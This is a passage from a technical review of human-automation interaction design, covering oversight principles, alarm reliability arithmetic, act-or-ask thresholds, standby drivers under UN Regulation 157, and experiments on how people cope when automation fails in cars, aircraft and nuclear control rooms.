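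### Workload and failures

Workload can be too low as well as too high. The FAA warns about automation that takes work away when people have little to do, such as during an aircraft's cruise, and adds work when they are busy, such as during take-off and landing. One remedy is to give people short periods of manual control during long stretches of automation, which keeps them involved and maintains their skills.

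The FAA's 2003 guidance says that nobody should have to do pure monitoring for more than 20 minutes at a time. A driver using BlueCruise on a long journey could exceed this. The figure comes from laboratory studies in which people got worse at monitoring in as little as 20 minutes, so it is not a precise limit for every job. The decline itself is better supported, since the FAA reports that it also affects experts in realistic simulations and real operations. Cardosi and colleagues moved the rule out of their draft chapter and suggested putting it in a standard on the design process.

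High workload can also make an override useless. Jalaeian and colleagues argue that people need time as well as controls to intervene, and that they should be able to manage the task without relying fully on the automation. The second condition is too strict for some systems. No crew of reasonable size could drive 1,000 taxis by hand, so the taxis need some other way to stay safe when their automation fails.

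The last principle, safe handling of failures, requires the automation to make its failures obvious, lose its abilities gradually where possible, and leave people or backup equipment able to keep things safe. In air traffic control, for example, aircraft broadcast their positions, and Cardosi and colleagues mention radar as a backup that can take over, perhaps less precisely, if the broadcasts fail. The hospital's dispensing unit followed this principle poorly when it froze and showed an unhelpful message about a printer.

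An automated system cannot report every failure, because it may not detect that anything is wrong. Jalaeian and colleagues describe a car whose sensors are covered in mud, so its software detects obstacles on a clear road. They want displays to show how the machine interprets the world alongside independent information about it, so that a person can notice any mismatch. This helps only if somebody is watching. For a car without a driver, designers need another check, such as a second kind of sensor.

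### A check question for each principle

An assessor can turn the eight principles into questions with yes or no answers.

| Principle | Question |
|---|---|
| Clear authority | For every action, does the person know who may take it and who may overrule it? |
| Observability | Can the person see what the automation is doing, including when it is compensating for a problem? |
| Predictability | Can the person correctly say what the automation will do next, wherever their own actions depend on it? |
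| Directability | Can the person change or stop an action in time, without first diagnosing the fault? |
| Calibrated trust | Does the person know in which situations the automation is less dependable? |
| Well-directed attention | Does the automation draw attention to urgent matters early enough to act, and hold back the rest? |
| Manageable workload | Can the person keep up in the busiest period and stay alert in the quietest? |
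| Safe handling of failures | If the automation fails without warning, can people or backup equipment still keep things safe? |

The assessor should answer the questions separately for each person and each function, because a single "yes" for the whole system can hide differences between them. In the San Francisco power cut, for example, a remote helper might have been able to see why a taxi had stopped and tell it to move, while a firefighter standing beside it could do neither.

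McDermott and colleagues ask users to rate a system as high, medium or low on each theme, and Jalaeian and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 5. Such ratings are good for comparing two designs, but a yes or no is better for deciding whether a design is acceptable, because a system rated "medium" on observability could display everything except the leak.

The answers should not rest on users' opinions alone. Cardosi and colleagues cite studies in which air traffic controllers had lower situation awareness when monitoring traffic than when actively controlling it, though they might judge it to be the same in both cases.

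### Interdependence analysis

The questions refer to what "the person" must see and do. Analysts can work out who needs what using Johnson and colleagues' interdependence analysis. For each task, they ask who can do it and how reliably, and then who could support them. Support may be necessary, as when a robot cannot lift a heavy object alone, or optional but useful, as when a person helps a robot recognise a coffee mug. The analysts choose which support to provide, then list what each party must therefore be able to see, predict and direct.

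The table applies this to two of Johnson and colleagues' examples, Fong's robot and a humanoid robot that has to pick up a hose.

| Task | Who can do it | Who can support it | What the operator must see | What the operator must foresee | What the operator must direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an obstacle is passable | The robot, but not always correctly | The operator | A picture of the obstacle | That the robot will ask before it goes on | Whether the robot drives on |
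| Check the grip on the hose | The operator | The robot, by sending sensor data | The hand and the hose, from a useful angle | The robot's next movement | A correction to the grip |

The second example comes from a virtual competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated robot. Johnson and colleagues' team first tried to automate grasping by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. This failed many times because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it either. The team then let the operator step through the recording and preview each movement, which made it possible to notice a bad grip, but fixing it meant abandoning the attempt and making a new recording. Only the third version let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

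In the competition, the team used about 50 such recordings over five attempts at the hose task, and only half of the recordings ran without intervention. Eight failed even with the operator's help, but the team recovered each time by trying again or using another method. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen and the other 1% through separate joint controls, but three of the five attempts would have failed without the joint controls.

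The team won with a score of 52, against 39 for the runner-up. This is encouraging but does not show how much the analysis contributed, because the teams also differed in other ways, such as their walking software. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the analysis. For an assessor, the method is probably most useful for showing what automating a task would take away, such as the operator's chance to check the grip.

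### When the principles conflict

More information improves observability but can raise workload. The imaginary power cut kept 100 remote helpers busy with requests that took 30 seconds each. An explanation that added five seconds to each request would require about 17 more helpers.

The published sets of principles disagree about how much information to show. Cardosi and colleagues want decision aids to present only essential information, while Jalaeian and colleagues want displays to organise data without reducing it. A common compromise is to show a short summary and let people open the details. This works only if the summary gives them a reason to look further. An operator who sees a normal water level has no reason to open a page about the pump, so the summary should include the flow. Johnson and colleagues aim for sufficient information rather than the maximum, and designers can use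 interdependence analysis to decide what is sufficient.

Directability can conflict with predictability in a similar way. McDermott and colleagues want people to be able to switch between levels of automation. But people have to remember each additional setting, and the FAA advises designers to keep the number of modes small because modes create opportunities for error. The hose task shows that removing rarely used controls has risks too. It seems safer to keep such controls available but make it obvious when they are active.

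The FAA wants automation to be reliable, but also reports that people may monitor it less carefully when it nearly always works. Designers can address this without making the automation less reliable, either by relying less on human monitoring or by giving people something useful to do.

Alerts also involve a trade-off between missed events and false alarms. Cardosi and colleagues advise that a decision aid should make recommendations if it is at least 70% reliable, citing research in which alerts of about that accuracy were better than none, particularly under high workload. An assessor would need to know how they define "reliable", because the alarm system described earlier had a high overall score even though most of its alarms were false.

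The most difficult conflict is between human authority and speed. A nuclear reactor can shut itself down in an emergency (a scram) without waiting for an operator. O'Hara and colleagues argue that people should generally be in charge of the automation and able to redirect it, stop it and take over, but that it can still start some actions itself. They accept automatic action where people cannot reliably act quickly or well enough, and where people have failed to take a critical action.

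Other sources differ on this exception. The FAA says that automation should not veto a user's actions unless there is too little time for the user to decide. Jalaeian and colleagues say that systems must always allow an override. McDermott and colleagues require automation to remain subordinate to the operator, but also advise designers to consider giving it final authority for some time-critical decisions.

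O'Hara and colleagues' answer is the most practical, because requiring people to approve everything would make fast protection impossible. Their answer doesn't settle whether an operator may cancel a shutdown that has already begun, so designers should decide separately who may start, prevent and cancel each automatic action. For example, Auto-GCAS can act without the pilot's permission, but its chevrons give the pilot a chance to pull up first.

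Designers who use the exception should also have to show that people are too slow, and that acting wrongly is less dangerous than acting late. An unnecessary reactor shutdown usually means lost electricity and money, while an unnecessary nose-down command near the ground can kill everyone on board. The case for letting a machine give that command without approval therefore needs to be much stronger.

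## Which interaction principles matter most for each form of automation

The eight principles apply to almost every automated system, but an assessor rarely has time to check them all equally well, so it makes sense to start with the one that the person's remaining job depends on most. If a machine only sounds alarms, for example, a person still has to decide whether to believe each one, so calibrated trust comes first. If a machine runs a whole process by itself, people have little to do until it breaks down, so failure handling matters more.

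Some of these links have stronger evidence than others. O'Hara and colleagues found that many experiments do not separate the level of automation from the kind of work the machine does, so it is hard to tell which one affected people. They also found that designers lack methods for choosing a suitable combination. The last column of the table gives the basis for each link. "Reasoning" marks a link that follows from the person's job but has not been tested directly.

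| Form of automation | The person's remaining job | Principle most likely to fail | Design response | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Deciding whether a signal is real | Calibrated trust | Cross-check sensors, and show how often alarms are false | Arithmetic |
| Analysing information | Noticing when the analysis is wrong | Observability | Show the inputs and their quality | An accident |
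| Choosing an action | Accepting or rejecting advice | Calibrated trust | Make the advice easy to check | An experiment with students |
| Carrying out the action | Taking over after a breakdown | Safe handling of failures | Keep people in practice, and provide a backup | Experiments, mostly with students |
| Shared operation | Doing some of the steps | Clear authority | Show who does each step | An accident, and reasoning |
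| Operation by consent | Checking each request | Manageable workload | Let the person set the pace, and ask only when it is worthwhile | Reasoning |
| Operation by exception | Responding to occasional requests | Well-directed attention | Warn early, and show the reason and the time left | Reasoning |
| Autonomous operation | Acting as a backup, if at all | Safe handling of failures | Let the machine reach a safe state by itself | A pattern across many studies |
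| Adaptable automation | Deciding when to change the division of work | Manageable workload | Offer a few settings and a quick way to switch | Experiments, and reasoning |
| Adaptive automation | Noticing that the job has changed | Predictability | Announce each change, let the person block it, and confirm it | Mostly reasoning |

A system usually matches several rows. For example, the Ford's cruise control carries out actions and shares the driving with a person, so an assessor would start with failure handling and clear authority.

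### Gathering information

Suppose one hour in every 1,000 contains a hazard, and an alarm system detects 99% of the hazards but also sounds in 1% of the safe hours. Out of 100,000 hours, 100 are hazardous and 99,900 are safe. The alarm sounds in 99 of the hazardous hours and 999 of the safe ones, so only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

An operator who works 40 hours a week would hear an alarm about every two weeks but a real one only about every six months. Most of these alarms would be false, but each deserves a quick check because it raises the chance of a hazard from 0.1% to 9%. An operator who knew only the 99% and 1% figures might mistakenly expect nearly every alarm to be real, and after a few months would probably make the opposite mistake and stop believing them.

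A system that caught every hazard would add only one real alarm to the 99, so the share of alarms that are real would still be about 9%. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of the safe hours would raise that share to about half.

*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, describes one way to do this, called signal validation. The software compares redundant or related sensors before it sounds the alarm. If two sensors must agree, and each has the rates above and makes errors independently, the system gives about 98 real alarms and 10 false ones in 100,000 hours. About 91% of the alarms are then real, but the system misses two hazards instead of one. The benefit shrinks if a single event, such as a surge in a shared power supply, can cause errors in both sensors.

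### Analysing information

Automation that analyses information often combines many readings into one simple picture, which can remain convincing after the readings become unreliable. Lee and Seppelt describe an example in *Human Factors in Automation Design*. The cruise ship Royal Majesty lost its satellite positioning signal, and its navigation system began estimating its position from speed and heading alone. The electronic chart still showed the ship on its planned route. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours while the ship drifted many miles off that route. They did not act on lights on the shore or changes in the colour of the water, and the ship ran aground.

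The chart on the Royal Majesty did not show how good its data was. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020) call for displays to show which inputs the automation is using and how good they are. A prominent message that the ship's position was only an estimate might have prevented the accident. One accident shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often.

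Automation can also remove information that nobody thought to put on a display. Lee and Seppelt mention paper mills that moved their operators from the factory floor to control rooms. The operators had relied on vibrations, sounds and smells, and the new instruments did not necessarily replace those cues. An assessor could ask experienced workers how they know something is wrong, then check whether the new display gives them an equivalent sign.

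### Choosing and carrying out actions

When a machine recommends an action, the person has to catch the bad recommendations. O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2008 experiment in which Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch had students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Some students handled faults by hand, some received a diagnosis, and some received a diagnosis with recommended actions. In the most automated version, the machine also carried out the actions once the student approved.

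Students did better with every automated version than without automation, and better still with more of it. But when the machine was wrong, they followed it in about half of the cases where they could have. This rate was about the same in all three automated versions, so requiring approval before the machine acted gave little extra protection. The researchers suspected that the students weren't carefully checking the machine's output against other information.

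A sensible response is to make checking quick. For example, a machine that diagnoses a leak could show the two readings that would look different if there were no leak. The experiment did not test this remedy, and professional operators may be more sceptical than students.

Automating the action itself adds another problem, because people lose practice. The same experiment found some evidence that students had weaker manual skills if the machine had carried out the actions for them. In another study with students, by Lorenz and colleagues (2001), the automation stopped helping in 10% of the trials. At the lowest level, the machine only guided students through finding a fault. At the middle level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended actions, and at the highest level, it carried them out unless the student objected within 45 seconds. When the help disappeared, students who were used to the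 middle and highest levels did worse than those used to the lowest.

O'Hara and Higgins conclude from studies like these that low and intermediate levels of automation make it easier to recover from a failure. The study by Lorenz and colleagues supports only part of this, since performance already suffered at the intermediate level, where students still carried out every action themselves. Perhaps people lose track of the situation as soon as a machine does the diagnosis. Having people carry out the actions may therefore not be enough, and designers should also let them practise diagnosing faults.

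Training has to cover the new job as well as the old one. Lee and Seppelt cite a US Coast Guard exam for radar operators in which 75% of the questions tested skills that newer radar had automated. The newer equipment tracked more ships at once, so operators needed more skill at interpreting the picture and applying the rules for avoiding collisions, skills the exam largely neglected.

### Shared operation

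When a person and a machine each do part of a task, there can be a step that neither does. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214 believed that the autothrottle, which can adjust engine power, was controlling their speed as they approached San Francisco, but it was in a "hold" mode and was not. For a time the pilots did not control the speed either, and they did not monitor it properly. By the time they tried to abandon the landing, the aircraft was too slow to climb away. It struck a seawall, and three people died.

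O'Hara and Higgins present this crash as a case of mode confusion, but it was also a failure to make authority clear. A pilot who sees the word "hold" has to remember what it implies. A display that showed "Pilot controls speed" would name the person responsible. It would still need to attract the pilot's attention when responsibility changed, and designers would have to test whether it did.

### Operation by consent: when to act and when to ask

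Operation by consent gives the person a chance to stop a mistake, but each request takes time to check. According to O'Hara and Higgins, experienced pilots prefer this arrangement. They may still not check every request well, and the students who followed a wrong diagnosis did so even though their approval was required. Calibrated trust therefore matters almost as much here as workload, which comes first in the table.

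Designers can reduce the workload by letting the machine do some things without asking. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, worked out in 1999 when this is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, B the benefit of acting when they do, and C the cost of acting when they do not. On average, acting is better than doing nothing when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + B).

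Suppose a control-room program could start a pump without the operator's approval. A correct start saves a little time (B = 4), but a wrong one could damage equipment (C = 36). The threshold is 36/40, so the program should act only if the probability that starting the pump is correct is above 90%. If the program could open a display instead, the benefit of opening the right one might also be 4, but a wrong display takes only a click to close (C = 1). The threshold is then 1/5, so the program should act if the probability that the display is the right one is above 20%.

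Horvitz also treated asking the user as an option. In a simplified version, the interruption from a question counts as a loss of Q, and the user always answers correctly and in time. Asking then gains p × B − Q on average. This is better than doing nothing when p is above Q/B, and better than acting when p is below 1 − Q/C.

If a question carries a penalty of 1, the program should ask about the pump when its confidence is between 25% and about 97%. Above that range it should start the pump, and below that range it should do nothing. It should never ask about the display, because the question is as much trouble as a wrong display. When the operator is busy and the penalty for a question is 3, the range for asking about the pump narrows to between 75% and about 92%. The program then leaves the pump alone in many cases where it would normally have asked. Operators need to know this, or they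 may take the lack of a question to mean that the pump is not needed.

The calculation is reliable only if the program estimates p accurately. Suppose the program estimates a 95% chance that the operator wants the pump, but the operator wants it in only 80% of such cases. The calculated gain from acting is 2 (0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 36), but the actual average is a loss of 4 (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 36).

The value of asking also depends on how accurately the operator answers. At a confidence of 80%, asking gains 2.2 if the operator always answers correctly. If the operator approves half of the unwanted starts, which is roughly how often the students followed bad advice, asking loses 1.4 and doing nothing would be better. A designer who adds an approval step should therefore measure how often people reject bad requests.

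### Operation by exception

Under operation by exception, requests for help are rare, and people may be busy with something else when one arrives. The request has to get their attention early enough for them to respond, and state why the machine needs help and how long they have. Without the reason, they would spend part of that time looking for the problem.

In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025), the machine's choice between leaving a person alone, prompting them and acting depends partly on time. (HCPS are human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and software together control physical equipment.) In the paper's example, a driver follows another car, and the controller estimates the risk from the gap and the time left before a collision. It leaves the speed to the driver while the gap is safe, gives a hint when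 the risk starts to rise, and brakes when the risk becomes critical.

A hint is useful only if the driver can still respond, so the controller needs a model of what the driver will do. Hajnorouzi and colleagues derived a 13-state model from a simulated driver and used it to compute a strategy that kept the cars apart in simulation. They tested the strategy only on a single-lane road and with no real drivers. A distracted driver might not respond to the hint as the model predicts, and the controller would then have to brake more often.

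### Autonomous operation

The case for putting failures first is strongest for autonomous operation. O'Hara and Higgins report that analyses combining many studies have found a "routine-failure tradeoff", in which more automation improves performance while everything works but worsens it when the automation fails. People monitor a reliable machine less, so they are slower to notice a failure and know less about the situation when they do.

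Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, calls a similar problem the automation conundrum. As automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to be aware of critical information and to be able to take over.

If possible, the machine should be able to reach a safe state without help. Where people have to act as the backup, they need to know at once that the automation has not worked. The NRC gives the example of a pump that should start automatically to supply water to a reactor's steam generators. If it has not started within a preset time after the signal, an alarm alerts the operators. They do not have to watch the pump, and the alarm directs them to one specific action.

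### Adaptable and adaptive automation

O'Hara and Higgins found that operators generally prefer adaptable automation, in which they change the settings themselves, and that it avoids surprises. But changing the settings takes work, and operators are least likely to spend time on it when they are busiest and most need help.

Designers can make the change quicker by preparing a few settings in advance. For example, one button might hand over a group of 10 tasks, so that the operator does not have to assign each one separately. Operators can also make some decisions before the busy period begins. In a proposal for military systems, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) suggest that operators choose before a mission which tasks the automation should take over, and under what conditions.

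Adaptive automation avoids this extra work because the machine makes the change, but people may not notice that their job has changed. Designers also have to choose what triggers the change. If the machine responds only after a person's performance drops, the help comes after the trouble has started. Bodily signals such as brain activity might give an earlier warning, but they can change very quickly, and ordinary movement around a control room interferes with measuring them. A trigger based on an event in the plant doesn't need these measurements, but it doesn't account for how the operator is coping.

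A trigger can also pass a task back and forth between operator and machine. Suppose the machine takes over a task when an operator's workload score rises above 70 and returns it when the score drops below 70. If the score varies between 68 and 72, the task could change hands every minute. Two thresholds would help, with the machine taking the task above 75 and returning it only below 60. O'Hara and Higgins suggest looking at how engineers deal with alarms that repeatedly switch on and off. They found no research establishing how long a setting should last or how many settings a person can keep track of.

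The NRC asks designers of adaptive automation to define everyone's roles in advance and to give operators controls for changing them. The system should also identify what is triggering a change, warn operators in time for them to block it, and confirm when it has happened. But a warning may not work in the situation where adaptive automation is most attractive. The FAA recommends that adaptive automation step in when a user ignores a critical amount of information, but that it not do so unexpectedly. Such a user may also ignore the warning. It would be safer to agree on the change beforehand and practise it, so that the user can recognise it even after missing the warning.

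There is some evidence that changing the division of work helps people detect failures. In a 1996 flight simulation, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants periodically take over engine monitoring from the automation. Afterwards, participants were about 66% better at monitoring for failures. This was the only direct test that O'Hara and Higgins found, and the participants were not professionals. The changes followed a fixed schedule, although in one version the task returned to the automation only if the participant was doing it badly. The result therefore supports giving people regular practice more than using machines that measure workload, and a simple rota might provide much of the benefit.

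O'Hara and Higgins also found that adaptive help tended to work better for gathering information and carrying out actions than for analysis and decisions. This may be because taking a reading or operating a valve is easier to hand over than partly finished reasoning.

### A procedure in a nuclear control room

A nuclear plant's procedures list the steps operators follow, in order. A computer-based procedure can read the plant's instruments, work out the next step and sometimes perform it. Under operation by consent, for example, a program starting a cooling system might perform a sequence of six steps and stop. The operator then checks the result and authorises the next sequence.

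The next sequence uses pump A, but the operator has just heard that maintenance staff will return pump B to service in 10 minutes and would rather wait for it. The program does not have this information, so the operator switches to shared operation and decides when to move on from each step.

| What the operator needs | Under operation by consent | Under shared operation |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A clear request to authorise each sequence | The name of whoever performs each step |
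| Progress | The sequences that are complete, and the result of the last one | Every step that is complete, incomplete or in progress |
| Control of pace | A stop after each sequence | A control for starting each step, and freedom to move around the procedure |
| Checking | The readings and logic behind the program's assessment | The same, plus prompts for facts that the program cannot sense |
| Disagreement | A way to refuse the next sequence | A warning when the operator departs from the procedure, without blocking the action |

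The table combines several NRC guidelines with reasoning about this example. The moment of the switch needs the most care. If the program has opened a valve but not yet started the pump it serves, the operator must know that the step is incomplete. The program might finish the step before handing over, or stop at once and show what remains. Either could suit a particular step, so designers should decide in advance and tell operators which to expect. The display should then confirm that the operator now controls the pace. Otherwise, the operator and the program might each wait for the other to act.

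After the switch, the program can still watch the readings that the procedure mentions, perhaps twice a second, and alert the operator if a condition from an earlier step comes up again. It can also warn that pump A has to start before a later step. The NRC wants such warnings to be advisory and training to make operators willing to go against the program when they have good reason, as the operator does in this example.

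Some information now has to pass from the operator to the program. If a worker closes a valve by hand and the valve has no sensor, the program cannot detect the change. It should prompt the operator to enter the valve's position, because otherwise its record of the plant's state will be wrong from that step on. The operator should also be able to see the readings behind each of the program's conclusions and override any that are wrong.

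If the program fails, the crew needs a paper procedure and a record of where they were. The NRC suggests that the system could print a status sheet every minute, listing the open procedures, the completed steps and the conditions the program was monitoring. The crew would then have to reconstruct at most a minute's work from memory. The record is more important in shared operation, since the completed steps may no longer follow the usual order.

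The switch should not affect the reactor's automatic protection, such as the emergency shutdown. One control room can therefore use shared operation for the cooling procedure and autonomous operation for the shutdown system. An assessor would check a different principle first for each.

### Should designs rely on a person on standby?

Frizell and Weir advise warship designers to avoid standby roles where possible, either by keeping the operator in control or by automating the whole task. But vehicle regulators have approved rules for cars that depend on a driver taking over.

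Besides the short notice and the complexity of the situation, Frizell and Weir object that the person on standby may be out of practice and may have the task only as a secondary duty. They also see a paradox, because automation that works in only a few situations saves little labour, but automation that works nearly all the time leaves people with little experience of the task.

*UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car, control its speed and ask the driver to take over when necessary. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties. An amended version has applied since January 4, 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes and for minimal risk manoeuvres, in which the car reduces the danger on its own,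 for example by stopping. Another United Nations version of the text requires any built-in screen that the driver is using for something other than driving to switch off as soon as the car requests a takeover.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Frizell and Weir accept standby for short tasks such as parking, where the driver can stay engaged. For cars, they also accept a formal handover when the automation approaches the edge of the area it can handle, as long as the driver has time to prepare and the car can pull over if the driver is not ready. They call this level 4. Cars with automated lane keeping usually count as SAE level 3, but a planned handover could look much the same in both.

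Sudden failure remains in dispute. Suppose a fleet of cars makes 10,000 takeover requests. Drivers respond to 9,500 of them, and the cars stop themselves after the other 500. The automation also fails 10 times without detecting the failure, so it gives no warning. With made-up crash rates, the results might be as follows.

| Event | Number | Share that end in a crash | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
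| The driver takes over after a warning | 9,500 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 |
| The driver does not respond, and the car stops itself | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| The automation fails without a warning | 10 | 9 in 10 | 9 |

The car's ability to stop strongly supports the regulators' position. If the 500 cars whose drivers did not respond had carried on, hundreds could have crashed, instead of about one for every two fleets' worth of requests. A longer warning might also reduce crashes among drivers who do take over, by giving them more time to understand the situation. But at 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds, which may be beyond the range of its sensors.

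Neither measure helps with the 10 silent failures, which cause nearly half of the crashes although they make up only about one in 1,000 events. These failures best fit Frizell and Weir's argument. An assessor should therefore ask how often the automation fails without detecting the failure, and give little or no credit for drivers rescuing the car when this happens. Takeover experiments can help estimate the crash rate after a warning, but not how often the warning will be missing.

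Frizell and Weir's advice also has drawbacks. A driver who is kept in control has to watch the road throughout, and the driver in San Antonio probably did not. A UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, treats such assistance as SAE level 2 and requires that it not harm the driver's control of the vehicle. This requirement is sensible but hard to meet if good assistance makes drivers less attentive. Automating the whole task avoids the problem only if the machine can handle everything in it, including its own failures. Frizell and Weir report no experiments, so we can't tell from their paper how much worse standby is than the alternatives.

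Frizell and Weir's argument is much stronger for machines that cannot simply stop. In 2009, faulty speed readings made the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnect over the Atlantic. The surprised crew had to fly by hand at high altitude and, according to the official investigation, probably never understood that they had lost only their speed readings. All 228 people on board died. A warship that has just taken damage is in a similar position, because stopping may make it easier to hit. For systems like these, designers should give people a standby role only if there is direct evidence that they can take over in the worst realistic case. Otherwise, designers should follow Frizell and Weir.

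Regulators are now making rules for cars that need no standby driver as well as for cars that do. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted rules for fully autonomous vehicles on June 24, 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China helped draft a related global regulation and is preparing its own mandatory standards, with detailed requirements for levels 3 and 4 and more user training to prevent misuse. Training could improve how drivers respond to a takeover request, but it would do little about failures the car does not detect.

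## How to test whether people can do the part the design gives them

The argument over standby drivers depends partly on how well people take over, which assessors can measure. They can also measure how well people do every other job a design leaves to them, such as checking a machine's advice or watching two systems at once, and until they do, the recovery rate in a safety assessment is a guess.

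Much of the concern about such jobs goes back to psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". As Young and Stanton (2023) recount in *To automate or not to automate*, Bainbridge argued that designers leave people whatever tasks the automation cannot do, which may not form a coherent job. One such task is taking over when the automation fails. In 1987, psychologist James Reason added the problem of lost practice. Years of experience with manual control are therefore weak evidence that someone can still take over after a year of watching a machine.

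### Turning an assumption into a test

1. Find every place where the assessment assumes that a person will notice, decide or do something.
2. Rewrite each assumption as a task with a starting event, a correct response and a deadline.
3. Recruit people who resemble the real users in training, experience and age.
4. Let the automation run without incident for as long as it would in normal use, then make it fail without warning the participants.
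5. Record what they notice and do, and compare it with the deadline.
6. Put the measured rate, with its uncertainty, back into the assessment.

The design of the Ford in the San Antonio crash assumed that a driver would brake for a stationary car that the cruise control ignored. Suppose the Ford is travelling at 75 mph (33.5 metres per second) and the stationary car comes into view 200 metres ahead. Stopping takes about 80 metres of firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, so the driver has the other 120 metres, or about 3.6 seconds, in which to start braking. The task to test is then "After an hour in hands-free mode, the driver brakes firmly or steers clear within 3.6 seconds of the stationary car coming into view." Researchers can run this task in a simulator and record whether each participant passes.

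The company's own engineers would make poor participants because they know about the 65 mph cut-off. Testing complete beginners could also give misleading results, since they may watch a new system more closely than they will a few months later.

An unannounced failure also surprises each person only once. After the first one, participants watch for another, so later trials measure something closer to their skill when they are alert. Both results are useful, but the assessor should keep them separate. Having a second group do the same task by hand also helps, because some events are hard to handle even without automation.

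### What to measure

A pass or fail gives the recovery rate, but it does not explain why people failed. Five measures help with that.

| Measure | How to get it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Track the person's gaze, or ask them to report anything unusual | People can look straight at a fault without recognising it |
| Time to correct action | Time the whole response, from the first sign of trouble until the situation is safe | A quick first movement may not be enough |
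| Situation awareness | Pause the simulator, hide the displays and ask what is happening and what comes next | Pauses can remind people to pay attention |
| Workload | Use questionnaires, a small extra task, or bodily signals such as heart rate | The methods often disagree |
| Reliance | Count how often people accept wrong output and reject correct output | Good judgement and blind trust look the same until the machine is wrong |

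The second measure would have helped with the 737 MAX, where the Lion Air captain pulled back on the controls within the assumed time but had not solved the problem.

Testers need more than one method to measure workload. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the methods researchers use with drivers. The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate their own workload, often on a 21-point scale. In the detection response task, drivers respond to a light, sound or vibration every three to five seconds, and slower responses suggest a higher workload. Pupil size and heart rate also change with workload, but they can change for other reasons too.

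### How much a small test can prove

Suppose 20 drivers take the test and all brake in time. The measured recovery rate is 100%, but if the true rate were 86%, a group of 20 would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.86 to the power of 20). So the result is good evidence only that the rate is above 86%. If two of the 20 fail, the same reasoning supports only a rate above 72%.

A test with no failures shows, with the usual 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least r if the number of people tested, n, is large enough that rⁿ is no more than 0.05.

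| Recovery rate to demonstrate | People needed, if none of them fails |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

In the earlier example, where a recovery rate of 99% meant harm once in 1,000,000 hours, a rate of 86% would mean harm about once in 71,000 hours. An assessor who has tested 20 drivers should use the lower rate, even if all 20 did well.

A car company could perhaps recruit 299 drivers for a test, but a reactor operator will not find 299 licensed crews. Anyone who claims that people recover from 99% of failures therefore probably has no test to support it. If the safety case needs a rate that high, adding a backup that works without people seems better than arguing about the number.

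### Do people with more automation cope worse when it fails?

Researchers have run many experiments of this general kind, mostly in laboratories. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Linda Onnasch, that combined 18 of them. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation. It rises when the machine does more of one kind of work, or goes beyond gathering information to choosing and carrying out actions.)

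Onnasch and colleagues ranked the versions in each experiment by their degree of automation and by how well people did with them, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means people always did better with more automation, −1 means they always did worse, and 0 means there was no consistent trend. The average was +0.51 for routine work, −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down, and −0.29 for situation awareness. O'Hara and Higgins reported the same trade-off between routine work and failures, which researchers call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

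These numbers show the direction of the effect and how consistent it is, but not its size, so a value of −0.34 doesn't mean that people did 34% worse. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and five of those showed a loss. The loss looked much more consistent, at −0.90, when the more automated version chose actions instead of only analysing information. But that figure appears to come from just two experiments, both with students.

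Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the trade-off applies to professionals doing complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a reply to the researcher David Kaber, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students. Airline pilots did better at routine work with more automation. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on anything measured. One group of military personnel showed no effect either, and another did worse at routine work. Only the study of controllers looked for a loss after a breakdown, and it found none.

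Kaber accepted that results in this field are inconsistent, but wanted to refine the models and keep using them, partly because designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the lack of an alternative does not make a poor prediction useful. They would rather build prototypes, try them in realistic conditions and draw design principles from the results.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report an experiment in which licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full control room simulator, with different amounts of help from a computer-based procedure system. Situation awareness increased with more automation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis predicts. The amount of automation had no effect on workload or on how the crews dealt with failures.

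Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections.

- The procedure system never failed. The "failure" was a valve in the plant that did not close, and automation that helps crews with such faults might well improve their performance.
- The measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open.
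- The operators' own ratings did show more trouble staying involved as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight.
- There were only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.

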